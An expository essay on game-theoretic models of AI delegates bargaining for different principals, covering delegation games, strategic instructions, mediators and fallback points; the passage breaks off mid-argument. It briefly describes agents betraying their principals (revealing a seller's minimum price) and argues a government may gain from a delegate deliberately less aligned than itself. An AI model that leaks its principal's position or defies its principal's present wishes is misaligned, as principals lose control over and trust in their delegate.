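# How to model bargaining between AI systems that act for different principals

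## What is being modelled, and why aligned AI systems still have to bargain

When a government, a company or a person (the principal) hands a negotiation over to an AI system (its delegate, also called an agent or representative in the literature), and the other side does the same, two AI systems bargain on behalf of principals who want different things. A model of such a negotiation specifies, precisely enough to calculate with, who the parties are, what each can do and how much each likes every possible result. It is used to try to predict whether the delegates will reach a deal and, if so, which one. Most of the tools come from economics and the study of war between states, and many are decades older than any AI system that could use them.

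AI systems have already bargained in this way for individuals, on a small scale. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees told the company's AI model, Claude, in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude models then haggled for them on an office messaging channel and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to the employees for approval. The employees afterwards handed over the actual goods.

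The usual example of bargaining between companies is purchasing, where a buyer's delegate negotiates the price with a seller. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty that arises when the seller asks how flexible the buyer is. A frank answer helps the seller put together an offer but weakens the buyer's position.

The stakes are much higher when AI systems bargain for governments. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two countries that claim the same territory. Each can give way or fight, and a fight harms both, whoever wins. No government is publicly known to have let AI systems settle a territorial dispute, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think that future systems might serve as negotiators in high-stakes military decisions.

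### The assumption

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves want. Suppose that someone has solved it, separately, for every pair of principal and delegate. Stated exactly: at each step of the negotiation, the delegate does what its principal would endorse if the principal knew what the delegate knows and had time to think it over. ("Would endorse" rather than "has ordered", because no principal can foresee every offer.)

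This claim is only about whose interests the delegate pursues. A loyal delegate can still misjudge the other side, and it cares about the other principal only as far as its own principal does. If a government wants its neighbour to prosper, for example, its delegate pursues that too.

The assumption that AI systems are aligned with their principals is false for current systems. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) catalogues the ways an AI agent can fail its principal, using the example of an agent selling a used car for someone whose minimum price is $12,000. The agent might tell the buyer the minimum when asked, keep it secret but accept $11,500 when the buyer threatens to walk away, or reveal that the seller is in a hurry. *Loyal Agents* likewise treats loyalty as something developers still have to train into a model.

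The assumption is still useful because it separates two sources of loss. If a disloyal delegate bargains badly, the solution is a better delegate. If loyal delegates reach a result that all their principals dislike, more loyalty will not help, and we have to examine the negotiation itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An AI system can have the wrong objectives, or it can have the right ones while nobody is able to check its work. Even without either problem, it can serve one group of principals at the expense of others. Solved alignment, in the sense above, removes the first two problems but not the conflict between principals. Hammond and colleagues also conclude that aligning AI systems with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

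### Two loyal delegates and a result that nobody wants

Utility is a number that represents how much a party prefers an outcome, including outcomes that depend on chance. For example, an even bet between outcomes with utilities 0 and 10 has utility 5. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all of a party's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. Comparing one party's utilities with another's therefore requires a further assumption.

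Now take two countries, North and South, whose delegates decide whether to build up arms or hold back. Clifton gives the arms race as a prominent example of a prisoner's dilemma, with utilities such as these (North's number comes first in each cell):

| | South holds back | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| North builds | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If South holds back, North gets 0 by building and −1 by holding back. If South builds, North gets −2 by building and −3 by holding back. North's delegate therefore concludes that building is better for North whatever South does, and South's delegate reaches the same conclusion about its own side. Both build, and each country gets −2.

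North's delegate had no better move, because holding back while South built would have got North −3 instead of −2. The pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to the others played. But both governments would have preferred −1 each. Going from (−2, −2) to (−1, −1) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. The outcomes from which no such change is possible make up the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that falls short of that frontier when the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. This definition includes arms races that never lead to fighting, as well as exhausted fisheries.

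Whether talking is enough to secure cooperation depends on the payoffs. Clifton splits the temptation to build into greed (what a party gains by building when the other holds back) and fear (the loss it avoids by building when the other builds). In the table, both equal 1. In the stag hunt, there is fear but no greed. Two parties who cooperate get 3 each, one who defects on a cooperating partner gets only 2, one who cooperates alone gets 0, and two defectors get 1 each. Cooperation is then the best reply to cooperation, so loyal delegates who can talk to and believe each other can agree to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk is not enough, because each delegate would serve its principal best by promising to hold back and then building.

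The four-cell table shows that two AI systems can each be loyal to their own principal and still produce a bad result for both sides. It leaves out that real arms races last for years, and that states watch one another and respond in kind. Clifton acknowledges this and says that many interactions need richer models. Joint harm from individually rational choices isn't unique to software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that jointly do harm while each rationally pursues its own goals, and lists counterparts in human markets, including bad-faith bargaining and the tragedy of the commons.

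If the two delegates could sign an arms treaty that held, North and South would have something to bargain about. Each side gets −2 without a treaty and −1 with one, but they would need to agree on its terms. Agreeing is easy if only one treaty is on offer. Usually there are many possible deals, some better for one side and some for the other.

### The two-delegate case

The following hypothetical case is simple so that readers can change one feature at a time and see how the answer changes.

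Delegate A acts for a government and delegate B for a company. They have to divide 100 units of computing capacity, and any split is possible. If they make no deal they fight over the capacity (in court, say, or by sabotage; the arithmetic is the same). A wins everything with probability 0.6, B wins everything with probability 0.4, and the fight costs each of them the equivalent of 15 units, win or lose. Utility equals units for both, which means that neither side minds risk as such, and that one may add A's utility to B's. Without a deal, then, they can expect:

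- A: 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45
- B: 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

These payoffs are a numerical example of Clifton's territorial dispute, in which a territory is worth *d* to each country, the first country wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*. The expected payoff from fighting is therefore *pd* − *c* for the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* for the second.

The pair (45, 25) is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. A bargaining problem consists of the disagreement point and the set of possible deals. The surplus is the total a deal adds to what the parties would get without one. Here it is 100 − (45 + 25) = 30, which is the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

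A will refuse anything below 45, and B will refuse anything below 25, so A can get at most 75. Every split that gives A between 45 and 75 leaves neither side worse off than the fight would. If they share the surplus of 30 equally, each gets 15 more than its fallback, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.

The delegates' loyalty doesn't determine which of these splits they will agree on, because the government wants 75, the company wants to hold the government to 45, and each loyal delegate pushes for what its principal wants. Nash equilibrium doesn't determine the split either. Suppose each delegate names a share, and they fight if the two shares add up to more than 100. If B insists on 40, A's best reply is 60, and if A insists on 60, B's best reply is 40, so this split is an equilibrium. But 50 and 50 is also an equilibrium, and so is 74 and 26. Singling out one division requires a bargaining solution,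 which is a rule that picks a division based on the possible deals and the disagreement point. The simplest example is to split the surplus equally.

*Project Deal* gives an everyday example. In parallel runs of the market, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger Claude model represented the seller, and for $38 when a weaker one did. If both prices were acceptable to both employees, as seems likely, then either deal left both of them better off than no deal, and the $27 difference was surplus that went to the seller in the first case and the buyer in the second.

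Since any fight wastes 30 units, it may seem odd that A and B would ever fight. Clifton considers three standard explanations from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon: the parties may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information about their strength and reason to misrepresent it, or the thing in dispute may be indivisible. The third explanation is weaker than it looks. Suppose A and B could not split the capacity but both trusted a simulator that has A win 60 times in 100. They could let one run of the simulator decide who takes everything, and skip the fight. A could then expect 60 units and B 40, each 15 more than from fighting. These figures match the equal split because A and B have equal costs. Clifton credits the argument to Robert Powell, another scholar of war, and concludes that commitment problems and private information are the more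 plausible causes. It is disputed whether very capable delegates would overcome these obstacles by themselves.

### How an AI delegate differs from a human envoy

Most of the theory was written for human bargainers, and much of it applies unchanged to software. The 45 and the 25, for example, are the same whether a person or an AI system negotiates. But some features of AI delegates do change the model.

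*Relative Principals* points out that some misalignment is built in when humans delegate to other humans, because the agent has values of its own. If we assume that alignment is solved, an AI delegate adds no interests to the negotiation, so its side of the model needs only the principal's utility. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that an AI agent faces no real consequences when it breaks an organisation's standards. The threat of a ruined reputation may keep a human envoy honest, but a penalty for an AI delegate's conduct has an effect only if it reaches the principal.

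An AI delegate also has code, and the other side might read it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, builds on earlier work about computer agents that are transparent to each other and can make commitments conditional on what they see. In the arms race, such a delegate could have an instruction to hold back if the other delegate's code contains the same instruction, and to build otherwise. If both delegates have this instruction, holding back is the best choice for each. The earlier work showed that such commitments can resolve prisoner's dilemmas when everyone has all the relevant information, but Di Giovanni and Clifton criticise it for neglecting private information. In practice, a delegate that shows its code must also find some way to prove that it will use this code to bargain.

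Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, so the same delegate can take part in many negotiations at once, including on both sides of the same one. In the market that counted in *Project Deal*, all 69 delegates ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Some decision theorists hold that a delegate facing a near-copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma can rationally cooperate because the other will probably choose as it does. Most game theorists reject this reasoning because one delegate's choice does not cause the other's. Even for those who accept it, the argument is only as strong as the correlation between the two choices, and two copies following different principals' instructions may not choose alike.

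*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems aligned with different people inherit those people's conflicts and act on them far too quickly for any existing human procedure to intervene. The essay also claims that only a human-driven, democratic process can settle such conflicts, since no AI system has the consent of everyone affected. That seems too strong for bargaining between two parties, because the employees in *Project Deal* agreed beforehand to honour whatever their delegates arranged, and they did. But they were colleagues with a $100 budget each, and Anthropic says it does not recommend leaving humans out in this way. A modeller should therefore ask at which points, if any, a principal can still intervene.

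Finally, AI delegates may have new ways to bind themselves. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change agents' abilities to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents. A delegate that can rewrite itself could delete its own option to back down, which would make its promises and threats more believable.

Much of this has yet to happen. The delegates in *Project Deal* bargained in ordinary English, with no fixed protocol, and did not settle terms by reading one another's code. A model of that market should therefore leave out code inspection, though a model of two governments' systems ten years from now should perhaps include it.

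### The choices a modeller has to make

The choices below are ordered so that each comes after the ones it depends on. For example, a modeller can't compute a surplus before specifying what each side gets without a deal.

1. The players. Does A's utility stand for the whole government, for the ministry that set A to work, or for A itself? (Models that give principals and delegates separate utilities are known as delegation games.)
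2. The fallback. Where do the 45 and the 25 come from, and can either side shift them before the talks start?
3. The terms. Which split between 45 and 75 will the delegates settle on, and does a rule or a sequence of offers determine it?
4. The joint policy. What if the principals have to run something together, and disagree about what is good and about what is true?
5. Commitment. Which promises and threats can a delegate make binding, and can it bargain through a program, a procedure fixed in advance that reacts to the other side's procedure?
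6. Information. What does each delegate not know about the other side's strength, costs and limits?
7. Clashing demands. Can two well-informed delegates still insist on shares that add up to more than 100, and what would reduce the damage if they did?
8. The number of parties. What changes when a third delegate can join one side, or when a deal between A and B harms somebody who has no delegate at the table?

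## Who the players are: principals and the AI systems that act for them

In the two-delegate case, A has the government's utility and B has the company's, so it makes no difference whether we call the principals or the delegates the players. This holds only if each delegate wants exactly what its principal wants, no principal chose or instructed its delegate with the other side in mind, and each principal has a single set of preferences. If any of these conditions fails, the modeller has to decide who the players are.

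### Principals, delegates or both

The simplest model leaves out the delegates and treats the principals as if they bargained in person. This model is a useful benchmark. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, tests whether AI agents do as well for the firms they represent as rational firms would do in an equilibrium that economists had already derived. An agent can fall short by giving value to the other side or by destroying value, either through delay or by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal.

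A model could instead include only the delegates, with whatever goals they actually have. It may predict what the delegates will do, but not how their principals will fare.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, include both. A delegation game consists of one set of actions and two payoff tables, one for the delegates and one for the principals. Only the delegates act. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets utility 6 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have preferences of their own:

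| First car, second car | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does (3 instead of 2, or 6 instead of 0), so both take it. If the passengers drove themselves, the first would never do worse by taking the beachfront, and the second would never do worse by taking the autobahn. They would probably end up with payoffs of 4 and 6, the best result for both. A model of the principals alone therefore predicts 4 and 6, and a model of the delegates alone predicts 3 and 3, but the delegation game shows that the passengers get 2 and 3.

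The first car's goal here differs from its passenger's, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of control. The cars have also jammed the same road, which they call a problem of cooperation. Each problem can come from a lack of alignment or a lack of capability, which gives four measures, all between 0 and 1.

Individual alignment is the similarity between a delegate's preferences and its principal's. Since utility scales are arbitrary, both sets of utilities first have to be put on a common scale. In the route example, this means subtracting the midpoint of each set's range and dividing by the largest distance from that midpoint (the magnitude). The first car's utilities of 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two lists is 4/3, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives an alignment of 1/3. The second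 car scores 5/6. Other distance measures give different numbers.

Individual capability is how well a delegate replies to what the others do. A delegate that always gets at least 90% of the way from its worst available reply to its best one scores 0.9.

Collective alignment is how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another. The two cars score 1/3 because each prefers to have the autobahn to itself.

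Collective capability is the share of the loss from selfish play that the delegates avoid by any means, such as talking, contracts or social norms. In equilibrium the cars' utilities add up to 6, and the maximum is 8. Two cars that play well individually and can guarantee a total of 7 score 0.5, because they have recovered half the difference.

Solving alignment, as the previous section defines it, raises only individual alignment to 1. Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that the principals can still lose almost everything there is to lose, even if each delegate is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable by itself. They also use the traveller's dilemma to prove that near-identical preferences among the delegates don't guarantee a good result. In that game, each player gains a little by naming a figure just below the other's, so they keep undercutting each other until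 both name the lowest figure allowed.

Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss *L*, meaning how far their average utility falls short of the highest possible average. With simplified symbols, it is:

*L* ≤ *M* + *r* × (*E* + (1 − *C*) × *G*) + *R*

- *M* is the cost of misalignment. It adds up each delegate's misalignment, weighted by how strong its principal's preferences are, and it is zero if every delegate is perfectly aligned.
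- *E* is the most that the delegates' individual mistakes can cost, in the delegates' own utility.
- *G* is the gap between the delegates' best average and their worst equilibrium, and *C* is their collective capability.
- *r* converts the delegates' utility into the principals'.
- *R* is a remainder that comes from calibration, which I explain below.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, but the actual loss can be smaller. Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each, set three of the measures to 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average utility rose as each measure increased, as expected. The limit was looser in larger games. In some games, tiny individual errors are enough to leave everyone close to the worst result.

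Capability is also much harder to estimate than alignment. Someone who sees the payoffs of both delegates and principals can work out alignment fairly directly. But if the delegates always play equally well, an observer can't tell how much better or worse they could have done.

### Calibration

If each delegate wants exactly what its principal wants, and the delegates' individual and collective capabilities are perfect, then *M*, *E* and (1 − *C*) × *G* are all zero. *R* may still be nonzero unless the delegates also have the same preferences as each other.

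To see why, suppose that A and B can choose between only two deals. One gives the government 60 and the company 40, and the other gives the government 68 and the company 27. Neither deal is a Pareto improvement on the other. The principals' total is 100 with the first deal and 95 with the second. Now suppose delegate A counts every unit as 2. A's preferences are the same as before, so it is still perfectly aligned. But if the delegates choose the deal with the highest total on their own scales, they compare 120 + 40 = 160 with 136 + 27 = 163 and take the second deal. The principals lose 5 in total, and the company loses 13.

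For this reason, Sourbut and colleagues can prove only that perfectly aligned and capable delegates reach a Pareto-optimal result for the principals. To guarantee the highest total, the delegates must also be calibrated, which means that the ratio of the principal's magnitude to the delegate's is the same for every principal-delegate pair. In the route example, the passengers' magnitudes are 1 and 3 and both cars' are 3, so the ratios are 1/3 and 1. (The paper's appendix prints these two the wrong way round.) Therefore, even if the cars had been fully aligned, the route that maximised the cars' total might not have maximised the passengers'.

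One might object that loyal delegates have no reason to maximise anybody's total. Delegate A wants as much as possible for the government, and that's all. The paper's appendix has an answer, which is that the weights need not be goals that the delegates hold. Under fairly general conditions, one can describe any efficient deal as the one that maximises some weighted total. The weights may come from the principals' instructions, for example, or from the rates at which the parties exchange different goods, and they may be unfair. On this reading, calibration describes whom the deal favours. But then the delegation game can't tell us in advance which deal that will be, and the modeller still needs a theory of the terms. (Some theories avoid the problem of scale. The Nash solution, for instance, selects the same deal however one multiplies A's utilities.)

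The delegation game also assumes that each principal has exactly one delegate and takes no action after delegating, but people may want to stay involved. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation among several parties, participants tended to prefer an AI adviser to an AI delegate, even though full delegation might have served them better. The paper suggests that they wanted to stay in control, but it also notes that nobody had told them how well the AI performed. A principal who approves each offer is a player with moves of its own. A principal who delegates fully still affects the result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites experiments in which delegated outcomes varied considerably from one principal to another.

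A principal can also act once, at the beginning. In *Delegated Contracting* (2025), the principal decides which menus of contracts its delegate may offer, and then the delegate bargains in private, with information the principal lacks. If the delegate and the other side don't agree, a default outcome follows. Such limits protect a principal from its own delegate and can also put pressure on the other side.

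### Choosing a delegate for its effect on the other side

An agent who is promised a commission only if a car sells for $10,000 or more has no reason to accept $9,500, and a buyer who knows this has less reason to offer it. A car owner who promises such a commission is delegating strategically, which means giving the agent aims that differ from the owner's in order to change what the buyer does. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces the idea back at least to a 1960 book by the economist Thomas Schelling.

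*Managerial delegation theory revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) recounts how John Vickers and others used delegation theory in the 1980s to explain why managers don't always maximise profit. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales will produce more than a profit-maximiser would. If a competitor expects this and cuts its own output, the owners can earn more than if they had told the manager to maximise profit.

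In the two-delegate case, suppose the delegates split equally whatever is left after both have received their minimums. At first, the minimums are the fallbacks of 45 and 25, so the split is 60/40. If the government then instructs A to refuse anything below 55, the minimums add up to 80. That leaves 20, so each side gets 10 on top of its minimum and the split is 65/35. The government has gained 5 by raising its minimum by 10.

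The company can do the same. If both raise their minimum by 10, to 55 and 35, the remaining 10 units give each side 5, and the deal is back at 60/40. If both raise it by 20, the minimums are 65 and 45. They add up to 110, no deal is possible, and the principals get the 45 and 25 that they expect from a fight. The table shows all the combinations (the government's result comes first):

| | B's minimum 25 | B's minimum 35 | B's minimum 45 |
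|---|---|---|---|
| A's minimum 45 | 60, 40 | 55, 45 | 50, 50 |
| A's minimum 55 | 65, 35 | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| A's minimum 65 | 70, 30 | 65, 35 | 45, 25 (fight) |

The principals are now playing a game in which the moves are instructions. Leaving both minimums alone is not an equilibrium, because each principal would gain by raising its own. If neither principal randomises, the table has two equilibria: minimums of 65 and 35, and minimums of 55 and 45. In both, the minimums add up to 100. If the principals could choose any minimum, every split from 45/55 to 75/25 would be an equilibrium, just as it was when the delegates named their shares, so strategic instructions move the dispute over shares to an earlier stage without settling it.

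They also create a risk of fighting. In a third equilibrium, each principal raises its minimum by 20 with probability 1/3 and by 10 otherwise. Both choose 20 one time in nine, and the delegates then fight. On average the government gets 58.3 and the company 38.3, so both do worse than if neither had tried to gain an advantage.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a much more general result in *Observable Contracts*. If everybody knows the contracts between principals and delegates, every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium doesn't rely on threats that a party wouldn't carry out.) This is encouraging for cases like the arms race, since the right instructions can make cooperation the only such equilibrium. But the result is not much help for predicting how a surplus will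 be divided, because it allows any Pareto-optimal division.

The calculation with the raised minimums assumes that B treats 55 as the government's real fallback. B could reply that the government would still expect only 45 from a fight. Whether this reply works depends on whether A would actually refuse an offer of 50.

In the previous section, loyalty meant doing at each step what the principal would endorse. Once B has made a final offer of 50, the government would rather have 50 than 45, so a delegate that is loyal in this sense accepts, and the instruction to hold out for 55 has no effect. To gain from the instruction, the government needs a delegate that will refuse the offer even though the government would by then want to accept it. In delegation-game terms, the government benefits from a delegate with an individual alignment below 1, at least if it can't call the delegate back. *Social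 physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent seems to have worked this way, by preventing people from changing course mid-game.

### Instructions that the other side cannot see

Suppose A's instruction is secret. B expects A to accept anything from 45 up and bargains accordingly. If the government secretly raises the minimum to 55, B doesn't know, so its behaviour doesn't change. The only effect is that A turns down offers between 45 and 55, which the government would have preferred to a fight. The government therefore has no reason to give the secret instruction, and B has no reason to expect one.

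Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, formalized this by proving that if the other side can't see the contracts, hiring delegates leaves the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. The theorem requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and it requires principal and agent to have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, a clause meant only to share risk with an employee, or to make the employee work harder, may commit the employee as a side effect, even if the other side doesn't see it. But an aligned AI delegate needs no commission to make it work and has no income to insure. Katz's exception for human agents may therefore apply less often to AI delegates, so it matters more whether the other side can inspect their instructions.

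Koçkesen and Ok point out that the other side may see that a principal has delegated, even if it can't see the instructions. In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will take the $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. The responder can instead hire a delegate, at a cost, under one of two contracts. The tough contract rewards the delegate for refusing the low offer, and the weak one rewards it for accepting any offer.

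The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. A low offer brings the proposer $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer brings $1 for certain. The high offer is at least as good if the proposer thinks the probability of a tough contract is 4/5 or more. In some equilibria, the proposer believes this and the responder hires a tough delegate. There are also equilibria in which the responder doesn't hire anyone, because the proposer would assume that the contract was weak. Koçkesen and Ok consider the equilibria without hiring implausible, because nobody would pay a delegate to accept an offer that they could have accepted themselves. The proposer should therefore conclude from the hiring that the contract is tough.

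I doubt that this inference carries over to most AI delegates. It requires that the delegate cost something and have no other use, as Koçkesen and Ok assume. A company that hands its purchasing to an AI system probably does so because the system is cheap and fast. A supplier who meets such a system learns almost nothing about its instructions.

### A mediator for the choice of delegates

If principals choose their delegates with each other's choices in mind, both can end up worse off before the bargaining begins. In their 2026 position paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of model, prompt and tools as a game played before the negotiation, much like the game of minimums above. They propose that a third party should intervene at this stage.

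In one of their invented examples, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. The cheap model is better for the first party whatever the second does, and the cheap model with the tool is better for the second. With these choices, each party gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used the expensive model and the second party didn't add the tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23.

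A mediator, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, could ban the tool. Both parties would still use the cheap model, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85, so the total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party would be slightly worse off than with the tool, so the ban isn't a Pareto improvement and the second party has a reason to oppose it.

A mediator can also use payments. Suppose one party prefers its delegate to negotiate in free-form language and the other prefers a structured format. They get 5 and 3 respectively if both use language, 3 and 5 if both use the structured format, and −2 each if the formats don't match. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to whichever party chooses language while the other chooses the structured format. Language is then better for each party whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. To be fair to both, the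 mediator can instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to each. Neither party gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each gets 4 on average.

Madmon and Tennenholtz tested two ways a mediator could intervene, using data that Shapira and colleagues had collected from bargaining between language models. Each of two principals could pick one of 13 models. Without a mediator there was a single equilibrium, with utilities of about 0.047 and 0.026. Restricting both principals to Google's Gemini models raised total utility by 11.26%, but only once the mediator had also excluded one Gemini model. Leaving that model in created another equilibrium that was worse than no mediation. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to principals who followed the recommendation, raised the total by 29.6%. The expected cost of the vouchers was about 10% of the original total. These figures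 come from calculating what rational principals would choose, and no real principals took part. The data also came from old models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may be quite different for current systems.

They discuss the objections that markets may correct themselves and that a mediator takes something away from whoever had the advantage. They also accept that a ban needs someone who controls the tools, and that payments need someone who can enforce them. A marketplace has this kind of control over its users, but it is hard to see who would have it over two governments. In the two-delegate case, a mediator who banned artificial minimums would bring the deal back to 60/40, but the government is also the party most likely to write the rules.

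### When the principal is a group

So far the government has been a single player with a single utility. Real governments contain ministries, legislatures and courts, and companies have boards and shareholders. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. At one level the negotiators bargain with each other, and at the other each has to get the result approved at home. Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval at home a side's win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

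Suppose that the minister who instructs A would accept anything above 45, but the legislature would reject any deal that gives the government less than 55. If B knows this, the deal moves from 60/40 to 65/35, just as it would if the delegate's own minimum were raised. The constraint may be more believable than an instruction, because the minister can't simply withdraw it. Suppose also that the company's board insists on 50. The two requirements add up to 105, more than the 100 available, so the delegates fight. A model with one player on each side would have predicted a 60/40 deal, which the minister and the chief executive would both have accepted.

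The other side may not know what the legislature will approve. Suppose B can make one final offer, and rejection leads to the fight. B believes the legislature would approve 50 units for the government with probability 0.5, and 60 units with probability 0.9. Offering 50 gives the company 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5 on average. Offering 60 gives it 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 25 = 38.5. B therefore offers more than it would to a minister who could sign alone. This gives the minister a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to get the legislature's approval.

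Treating a group as one player is safe if its members agree about what they want from this particular negotiation. All the ministries might simply want as much computing capacity as possible, for example. It gets harder when a deal covers several issues, such as how much capacity the government gets, when it gets it and who may inspect it. Suppose that three ministries rank three deals like this:

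- Defence: X, then Y, then Z
- Treasury: Y, then Z, then X
- Research: Z, then X, then Y

The ministries prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to give X a higher number than Y, Y a higher number than Z, and Z a higher number than X. A delegate that followed the majority at every step could trade Y for X, X for Z, and Z for Y, and end up with Y again.

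If the ministries vote on X and Y first and then put the winner against Z, the government will ask for Z. If they begin with Y and Z, it will ask for X. A model of this negotiation has to include the ministries as separate players and a rule for who decides the order of the votes.

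## What each side gets without a deal

The figures of 45 and 25 in the two-delegate case assume that the parties fight when the talks fail. If something else would happen, the disagreement point is different and so are the likely terms. There are four common possibilities. The parties may carry on as before (the status quo), or break off relations and manage without each other (withdrawal). A law or an earlier contract may determine who gets what (a legal default). Or they may fight it out (a contest). Here is an invented version of each for the same 100 units:

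| What happens without a deal | A gets | B gets | Surplus | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: the government uses 30 units, the company uses 50, and 20 lie idle | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40, 60 |
| Withdrawal: neither can run the capacity alone, so all of it lies idle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| Legal default: a court awards them 30 and 70, and each pays 5 in legal costs | 25 | 65 | 10 | 30, 70 |
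| Contest: they fight, as before | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60, 40 |

The government's share ranges from 30 to 60, even though the capacity and the rule for splitting the surplus stay the same. Under that rule, A gets 50 plus half the difference between the two fallbacks, so in a contest it gets 50 + (45 − 25)/2 = 60. Lowering both fallbacks equally does not change the split, but it leaves both sides worse off if they fail to agree.

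To choose between the rows, a modeller has to ask what the parties would actually do once talks had failed. In the status quo row, the government has 30 units and could expect 45 from a fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls such a party dissatisfied. It would attack, so the fallback is the contest. But suppose each side already uses 48 units. Then neither would gain by attacking, the disagreement point is 48 and 48, and the equal split is 50/50. A model that still used 45 and 25 would give the government 10 units too many, on the strength of a fight that it has no wish to start. (In some models with alternating offers, an option to walk away affects the terms only if it beats what the party would get by staying.)

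### The costly contest

The standard model of a contest comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, has two states dispute a point on a line from 0 to 1, such as the share of a territory that state A will control. As in Clifton's territorial dispute, A wins a war with probability *p* and the winner takes everything, but here each side has its own cost of war, *c*<sub>A</sub> or *c*<sub>B</sub>, both greater than zero. If neither side minds risk, then:

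- A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and prefers any larger share to fighting.
- B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, and prefers peace as long as A's share is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so it is never empty. In the two-delegate case, it is the range from 45 to 75 units. An equal split of the surplus gives A a share equal to its probability of winning plus half the difference between B's cost and A's.

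A dissatisfied government may well do better by fighting than by accepting the status quo, but some settlement would be better than war for both sides. So "we had more to gain than to lose" doesn't explain a war.

The effect of the costs depends on their size relative to the stakes. If A and B fought over 1,000 units with the same odds and the same costs of 15 each, their fallbacks would be 585 and 385. The range would still be 30 units wide, but that would be 3% of the stake instead of 30%, so a small misjudgement would be enough to miss it.

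The split also depends on who bears the damage. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of the prize. If the fight destroys 30 of the 100 units, A expects 0.6 × 70 = 42 and B expects 0.4 × 70 = 28. The surplus is still 30, but dividing it equally now gives A 57 and B 43, because A, the more likely winner, bears more of the loss.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions: both sides know there is a single true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ; neither side likes risk for its own sake; and the parties can divide the stake as finely as they like. Dislike of risk only widens the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose each party's utility is the square root of the units it gets. If fighting cost nothing, it would give A an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 = 6, the same as 36 units for certain, and would be worth 16 certain units to B. Both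 would still prefer any split that gave A between 36 and 84 units. A party that loves gambling might prefer the fight to every split, though Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like that.

Rational parties may still miss such a deal for the three reasons already mentioned: private information, an inability to commit and an indivisible stake.

### Indivisible stakes

Suppose the 100 units are a single computing cluster that only one party can operate. Whichever party gets it, the other is left with 0 and would do better to fight, since the company expects 25 from a fight and the government expects 45.

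Fearon accepts this logic but thinks that few real disputes fit it, because parties can usually create intermediate deals:

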